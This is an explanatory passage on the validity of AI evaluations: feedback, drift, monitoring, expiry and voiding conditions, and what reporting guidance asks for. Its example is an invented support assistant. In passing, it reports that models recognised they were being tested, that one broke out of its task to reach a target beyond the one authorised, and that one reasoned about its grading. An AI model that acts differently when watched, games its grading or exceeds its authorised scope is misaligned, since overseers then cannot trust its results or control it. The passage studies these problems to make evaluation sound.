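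### When outputs shape later inputs

In most benchmarks, the answer to one item has no effect on the next item. But in a conversation, each reply affects what the user writes next, and an agent's actions change the files and web pages it reads later. Engineers call this feedback. It makes fitting a model to the data harder because the input is then correlated with the noise.

Suppose a heater's output y rises by one unit for each unit of input u, apart from a disturbance e. A controller reduces the input by as much as the output rises, starting from a setting r that a person changes independently:

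y = u + e

u = r − y

Solving the two equations gives y = (r + e)/2 and u = (r − e)/2. If R is the variance of r and E the variance of e, a line fitted to y against u has the slope

slope = (R − E) / (R + E)

The true slope is 1. If the person's changes have nine times the variance of the disturbance, the fitted slope is 0.8. If the variances are equal, it is 0, as if the heater did nothing. If nobody changes the setting, the fitted slope is −1, which describes the controller, not the heater.

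Feedback can also make the independence test give the wrong result. Least squares always removes the correlation between the residuals and the current input, so the wrong line passes the test. The residuals of the true model are the disturbance e, which has a correlation of −0.71 with the input when the variances are equal, so the true model fails. Correlating the residuals with r instead gives the correct result, with a correlation of 0 for the true model and 0.71 for the wrong one.

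MathWorks' advice to set aside correlations between residuals and later inputs is enough only if disturbances do not last. If a draught cools one reading, feedback raises the voltage, and the draught may still be cooling the next reading. Even a correct model's residuals can therefore correlate with earlier voltages, so under feedback the whiteness test matters even to someone interested only in the effect of the voltage.

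The same issue appears in conversations. Suppose 1,000 customers write to the support assistant, 800 with easy problems and 200 with hard ones. Each reply solves an easy problem 95% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, however long the conversation has lasted. Customers keep writing until their problem is solved.

| Message | Customers still writing | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
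| First | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Second | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Third | 130 | about 28 | 21% |

The assistant does equally well on each kind of problem throughout, and only the mix of customers changes. An evaluator who checks residuals by message number would still find a steep decline and might blame long conversations. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs something that plays the role of r, such as assigning problems at random to the first or third message.

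Benchmarks with prewritten user messages also remove the feedback, as in the system-switching experiments of Khraishi and colleagues. This narrows the validity domain, because a scripted customer never reacts to a confusing reply.

Agent tasks have a related gap. An evaluator might give an agent a correct record of the first 19 steps and score only the twentieth, as in one-step-ahead prediction. If every step succeeds 98% of the time, the agent scores 98% on that test. If the agent has to complete all 20 steps itself and cannot repair mistakes, it succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

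The evaluator can also adapt to the model's responses during a test. Some automated auditors rewind a conversation and try another message when the first attempt is unproductive. If one of four branches shows a failure, the failure rate is 25% averaged over branches, 100% if a failure in any branch counts, and either 0% or 100% if only the last branch counts. A report has to state which scoring rule applies.

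### Separating drift from ordinary variation

Developers can change a system without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

An announced fallback arrangement can still change which system replies. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so an update can change the share of questions each system answers.

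Evaluators can detect such changes by giving the system the same reference items again. An AI system often gives different answers to the same question, so evaluators first need to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation before changing an agent's language model. They kept the agent's other parts the same, including its role description, memories and rules.

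Kang and colleagues tested agents on 96 items, each of which asked for a decision in a regulated workplace and then challenged the agent's choice in a second message. Three language models each answered every item five times in each of four set-ups. In two of these set-ups, the agent had identical files but a fresh session, so the difference between their results was used to estimate ordinary variation. Kang and colleagues reported drift only if changing the language model moved the compliance rate by more than this difference and the 95% interval excluded zero.

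| Comparison | Change in compliance, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM repeated | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Gemma repeated | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| DeepSeek repeated | +0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| GLM replaced by Gemma | +3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek replaced by Gemma | +2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM replaced by DeepSeek | +0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Two of the three replacements therefore count as drift, though the second only narrowly, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs. The third is weak evidence of stability. Its interval extends to 3.5 points, so the test could have missed a change as large as the one between GLM and Gemma.

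All three agents expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking them about it would have revealed nothing. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two.

Kaplan's method adds two figures that make a result of "no change" easier to interpret. One is the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Suppose the support company keeps 400 reference questions and the assistant answers 90% of them correctly. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 2.1 points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 6 points. Detecting a drift of 2 points would take about 3,500 questions, though comparing the answers question by question can reduce that number.

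The other figure is an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval of the difference. An interval from −1 to 3 points gives a bound of ±3. The reader can then decide whether a hidden change of that size would matter.

The floor also has to include all ordinary variation. Kaplan found that an unmodified system's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the drift Kang and colleagues detected. The two studies used different systems and questions, but a floor measured in two back-to-back sessions is probably too low for comparing results obtained months apart.

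Reference items detect drift only under the settings in which evaluators run them. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful, then asked it questions that test whether it seeks more resources or influence than its task needs. The share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice, which is within the noise. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it was 30.4 points lower. A company that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore see a drop that a test with reasoning on had missed.

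Some changes need a different comparison:

| Change after the test | What repeated reference items show | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the system | A shift beyond the floor | Runs in every setting in use |
| The system gets a new tool | Nothing, unless an item triggers the tool | New items that call for the tool |
| Users change what they ask | Nothing, because the items are fixed | A sample of recent inputs |
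| The items enter training data | A rise that looks like progress | Fresh items written in the same way |

Suppose a system would get 60% of the reference items right without having seen them, but has memorised a random tenth of them. Its score rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%, although it is no better at new questions. Keeping the items private delays memorisation, but a company that sends them to an outside provider every week has to trust the provider not to train on them.

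### Why monitoring deployed systems is hard

Records from actual use are the only data with T = 0, so monitoring complements testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-4, collects obstacles to monitoring from three workshops with more than 250 participants and from 87 publications. It documents what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common each problem is.

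Many of the obstacles come from lacking a reference point. Once a system is in use, nobody knows the correct answer to most questions, and expert labels come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Workshop participants asked whether teams had set a performance baseline, and wanted thresholds that trigger a review when performance departs from it. Without a baseline and a threshold, a team cannot tell drift from ordinary variation.

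Users also change their behaviour as they use a system, and workshop participants asked how to document this. Pop-up surveys are a poor guide because most people ignore them and those who respond tend to be unhappy. Rao and colleagues note that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. Vendors also release new features faster than some organisations can check them.

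Nobody has settled how often to re-evaluate a system or which events should trigger a re-evaluation, but a report on a particular test can still specify both for its own result.

### Expiry conditions and voiding signals

An expiry condition is an event after which a result is no longer valid, such as the developer releasing a new version. A voiding signal is evidence that the result was never valid for its stated purpose, such as the discovery that the system had trained on the test items. The difference matters to a buyer who relied on the result last month, because an expired result may have been sound then but a void one was not.

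Expiry conditions work best when staff can check them without running a test, for example by looking at a version number, a prompt or a list of tools. An expiry date helps cover changes that nobody announces. Regular runs of the reference items can trigger an earlier retest, but the limit for triggering one has to allow for repeated checks. If the checks are independent, a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in half a year. A limit of three standard errors reduces this to about 7%.

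Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. It explained that the model had often mentioned being in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in the ExploitGym benchmark and placed a second solution in the surrounding test software, which an agent could get by breaking out of the task. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) notes that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the instances. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not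 establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test recognition.

Publishing the result with its recognition rate is more useful than withholding it. Readers can then discount a good result and still learn from a bad one, provided the report sets in advance the rate at which it will no longer make a claim about actual use. For the support assistant, the entries might be:

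| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Expires | 31 August, or on any change to the version, prompt or tools |
| Retest if | Accuracy on 400 private questions falls by more than three standard errors |
| Void if | The test questions turn up in training data, or the assistant mentions a test in over 5% of trials |
| Inputs to recheck | Monthly sample of 200 recent customer messages |
| Could not test | Replies when no test is under way; silent recognition; customers' reactions to wrong replies |

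The 5% threshold is a choice, not a standard. A rate below it does not show that the assistant failed to notice the test, because the assistant can mention tests less often while recognizing them more often. The company could test customers' reactions in a later trial with real users. It could reduce its uncertainty about the other two by having experts check a random sample of real conversations, but only after customers had started to rely on the assistant.

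## What evaluation reports are asked to state

A careful company could adopt the expiry dates and voiding signals above on its own. Governments and researchers have published a good deal of advice on evaluation reports since 2025, and nearly all of it calls for a description of the test conditions. Much less of it deals with misfit, where a result or a fitted model is wrong.

### Guidance from governments

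In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and NIST accepted comments until 31 March. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the guide advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and to say whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. It also advises them to give confidence intervals and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

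None of the nine practices in the NIST AI 800-2 draft is a residual check, though the draft includes some elements of one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its advice to consider publishing item-level results and its warning that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as the prompt format. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that works on safety standards for AI agents, objects that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and gives no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a repeat.

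The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, builds on the NIST draft. The network's members are nine countries and the EU. The guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, state the scope and acknowledge what they left out. It also tells them to record the system's version, its settings, the company that runs it and whether its safeguards were on. Finally, it tells them to adjust prompts on one part of the test items and report results only from another part, just as engineers estimate a model on one set of data and validate it on another.

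This guide comes closest of the government documents to asking for a residual check. It advises evaluators to read the records of failed runs and odd outputs, sort the failures into types, track patterns across runs, and investigate large differences between their scores and published ones. Reading failures will not reveal a surprising success, such as a correct answer to an item far beyond the system's usual level, which may mean that the system had seen the item before. The guide recommends separate checks for cheating, but spotting improbable successes also requires a prediction for each item. The guide does not cover interpretation of results, tests of AI agents or deliberate attacks.

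Of the government documents, only the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has legal weight. In its Safety and Security chapter, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code suggests that they show external validity by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world.

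Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each AI model before they release it. The report contains all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It explains the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and lists foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report. The assumptions and conditions amount to a validity domain for the safety justification as a whole, but not for each score.

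Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update. A near miss is somewhat like a large residual, because the developer's risk estimate gave little reason to expect it. But the code does not call for developers to test before release whether such errors follow a pattern.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but that regulators presume signatories who follow it comply with the AI Act. Developers who don't sign have to show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026. The commitments concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so they don't require a company to report how often its support assistant answers warranty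 questions incorrectly.

### Proposals from researchers

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) turns 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice into a common record for published results. A card places each result in a five-level hierarchy instead of listing only the system, benchmark and score. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy result on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Without this detail, a reader might take the score to cover every version of MATH. The cards also flag missing settings and scores that differ between reporters.

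Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository, supplies the cards with data on individual test runs. It includes tools that convert the output of common testing software. Evaluators can record the randomness setting, the length limit, the prompt template and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. The format doesn't include analysis of the runs, but it can store item-level results, so anyone can fit a model to them and check the residuals.

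Measuring how much an AI system helps people takes a trial that randomly assigns some of them to work with it, because benchmarks cannot show this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials. The guidelines say each study should state the population, task, organisation and AI version for which its findings hold, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. They also call for sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under other reasonable assumptions, and for a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims.

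| Document | Tested conditions | Excluded conditions | Assumptions | Checks for misfit | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Yes | Warns against overgeneralising | Whether the benchmark is a stand-in | Sensitivity analyses | Nobody |
| International Network guide | Yes | Yes | Reasons for the choice of tasks and metrics | Reading failed and odd runs | Nobody |
| EU code, safety chapter | Yes | Conditions that would undo the safety case | Yes, about use | Output samples; incidents after release | Signatories |
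| Evaluation Cards | Yes | The benchmark's known limitations | Partly, under validity | Flags scores that disagree | Nobody |
| Every Eval Ever | Yes | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose | None, but stores item-level results | Nobody |
| Trial guidelines | Yes | Yes, with the evidence needed to extend the claim | Yes, as threats to validity | Sensitivity analyses | Nobody |

None of the six makes residual tests a standard entry, but one kind of residual check does have organised support. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other US organisations ask for results broken down by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. Such a breakdown is an independence test with the protected group as the input. NFHA had tried the draft's practices on AI systems that recommend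 houses to buyers, to see whether they steer people by race, and found that existing benchmarks could not detect this kind of discrimination.

### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues also used their cards to measure current practice. They collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks, and used software to match different names for the same model or benchmark. They then checked which fields each record contained.

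| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of AI model and benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2% |
| Results from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

When a developer and an outsider reported the same measurement, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers filled in none. These figures describe the database records, so a setting that a developer gave only in a long PDF may count as missing. But buyers who compare scores on a public site usually see the record, not the PDF. Results disagreed in about half of the comparable cases, which also suggests that unstated conditions matter, although updates or mistakes may explain some of the differences. The audit did not count residual checks.

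Developers' longer reports can contain much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared several developers' reports with the EU code's rules on drawing out an AI model's full abilities. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible limits on text length in cybersecurity tests and, in tests on chemical and biological risks, scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such details change the meaning of a score, because a system that usually fails a task may still solve it at least once in five attempts.

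A report can describe a test clearly and still include a claim that the test doesn't support. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, the NIST centre, since renamed, that produced the AI 800-2 draft. About 30 AI models were right about half of the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale's research lead said that one aim was to learn how much a novice gains from using such a model. Accuracy on expert-written questions can show what information the models provide, but measuring a novice's gain requires the kind of trial that the guidelines above describe.

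### A validity statement for the support assistant

A company could fit the missing entries on one page. The invented statement below uses the share of fully correct replies as its measure, because the earlier test had no failures in 300 trials and so no variation for a fitted model to explain.

The company fitted its model to 6,000 runs, 300 in each of the 20 combinations of the pair design. It then picked 10 of the other 100 combinations at random and ran 300 new messages in each.

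| Entry | Support assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | The first attempt at a reply is fully correct for 90% of messages (95% interval 86% to 93%) if all 120 combinations are equally common |
| System and dates | Version 3.1 with the support prompt of 28 April, tested 2 to 6 May |
| Tested conditions | English, Spanish, German and Japanese; 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 words of context; order lookup on or off; five topics; 30 of the 120 combinations run directly |
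| Exclusions | Other languages and tools, longer contexts, more than six earlier messages, hostile users |
| Fitted model | One overall level plus separate effects for language, context, tool and topic (11 parameters) |
| Main assumption | Each condition has the same effect on the odds of success whatever the others are |
| Fit score | 55% on the 10 new combinations |
| Residuals by condition | Nine combinations within 2 points of the prediction, one 8 points below it: fail |
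| Residuals by order of runs | Correlation with the previous run 0.01, 99% band ±0.05: pass |
| Residuals by grader | Two graders differ by 0.4 points, standard error 1.1: pass |
| Known misfit | Japanese warranty questions, 50,000 words, lookup off: 74% correct, 82% predicted |
| Could not test | Silent recognition of the test; customers' reactions to wrong replies |
| Expires | 31 August, or on any change to the version, prompt, tools or graders |
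| Void if | The messages turn up in training data, or the assistant mentions a test in over 5% of runs |

The fit score is the fit percentage that engineers use, applied to success rates. The observed rates in the 10 new combinations ranged from 74% to 97%. Their squared distances from their average sum to 406, and the squared residuals sum to 82, so the fit is 100 × (1 − √(82/406)) = 55%. With 300 runs in each combination, chance moves an observed rate by about 1.7 points, so even a perfect model would score about 73%.

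The Japanese combination contributes 64 of the 82. Its residual is 3.6 standard errors below zero, which is too large to attribute to chance in a set of ten. The other nine are no larger than chance would produce. The pair design could not have revealed this failure, because it included Japanese warranty questions only with 10,000 words of context and the lookup on.

Since one of the 10 randomly chosen combinations failed, some of the untested ones may fail too. At 95% confidence, as many as 38 of the 100 combinations outside the pair design could have a misfit that 300 runs would reveal. The interval of 86% to 93% comes from how much the 10 combinations differed, so it allows for these misfits, but only in the average over all customers. The company could test the 18 remaining Japanese combinations that have 50,000 words or the lookup off, or route long Japanese messages to staff until it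 has done so.

The whiteness test uses the order of the runs. If the provider had changed the system on 4 May, the assistant's errors might have clustered on the days after the change, and neighbouring residuals would have been correlated. The entry for graders reflects a problem that NFHA had in its housing test. A provider may withdraw the AI system that marks the answers, forcing the company to replace it, and this can shift scores even if the assistant stays the same.

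### The cost of a longer report

The statement is based on 9,000 runs, 30 times as many as the original test. The pair design needs 6,000 runs just to cover the conditions, and the 3,000 new runs test whether the fitted model works outside them. The three residual checks reuse those 3,000 runs, so they require only an analyst's time. Reporting the version, prompt, dates and exclusions takes almost no extra work, because the company had to settle them to run the test.

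A small evaluator can start by stating the conditions and exclusions, then add average residuals by condition, and test new combinations of conditions only if a wrong prediction would have serious consequences. The International Network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should put first. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends matching the amount of disclosure to the system's risks. The EU code lets small companies give less detail.

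Staff time may be a greater obstacle than computing. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted documentation filled in by hand, and designed their cards to draw on existing sources automatically. But software can only collect what somebody recorded, and the 96.5% figure suggests that evaluators often don't pass on even the settings.

### Boilerplate

Required sections on limitations can fill up with sentences that fit any evaluation. For example, OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which is true of any tested AI system. Readers learn more from a statement that could turn out to be wrong, such as a claim that a support assistant answers 74% of a set of Japanese questions correctly, which anyone with access to the assistant can test.

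A fixed template doesn't guarantee specific entries, and ISED warns that overly rigid formats can encourage gaming. For example, a company could run three residual checks that it knows its system will pass. Choosing the new combinations at random and naming the checks before the results are in would make this harder. It also helps if the entries have consequences. Under the EU code, the conditions a developer lists can later force it to update its report, although this may also tempt developers to list as few conditions as possible.

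Reading the outputs also guards against reports whose numbers are precise but measure the wrong thing. NFHA's automatic scoring of the housing test missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates, which staff found by reading the raw data.

### Disclosure that helps people game the test

Corporate Compliance Insights reports that another NIST draft, AI 200-2, discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer who knows the test items can train on them, so Scale keeps the DualChem questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that also tests AI models on data they have not seen.

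A validity statement can show a buyer which languages, context lengths and topics the company covered without revealing any test items. A known misfit is harder to disclose safely, because a developer could fix exactly that combination and leave similar ones alone. Using new random combinations in the next test would catch some of this.

For safety tests, an entry on misfit may help attackers find a weak spot. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who need to know the vulnerabilities to fix them. Similarly, under the EU code, the AI Office sees the full report and the public sees at most a summary. Buyers then have to trust that someone with access has checked the entries they can't see. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold jailbreak methods, but a poor one to withhold the software version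 or the languages tested.

### Readers who want one number

Many people who use evaluation results must choose quickly, and a page of conditions may only confuse them. A single score can be enough to rank systems on the same test if the gap between their scores is large enough. In ISED's example, a system that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a system that gets 87 right may be no better.

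Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough, even when it is measured well. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails the same tasks in every run and the other fails different ones each time. A company can give people the tasks that the first agent fails, but it can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail.

The researchers recommend that reports add separate scores for consistency, robustness to changed wording or faulty tools, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe its failures are). They tested 14 AI models released between early 2024 and late 2025 in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily across these releases, but the researchers' overall measure of reliability improved only marginally. They used few benchmarks and call these findings preliminary. Current systems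 may differ, but the result shows that a rising accuracy score does not by itself mean a system has become more dependable.

The four scores in a reliability profile are still summaries, and errors in the test distort them as well. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was rightly confident in its answer looked overconfident. Keeping only tasks with verified answers improved the predictability scores of almost every agent. A reliability profile therefore needs its own residual checks.

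NIST's general framework for AI risk already defines reliability as performance without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A headline number can also include its time interval and conditions. For the support assistant, it would be 90% correct until 31 August, in four languages and with up to 50,000 words of context. The Princeton researchers point out that 90% may be good enough for a system whose work a person checks but too low for one that acts alone. The company would also need to put the 74% next to the 90% for the staff who handle long messages from Japan.
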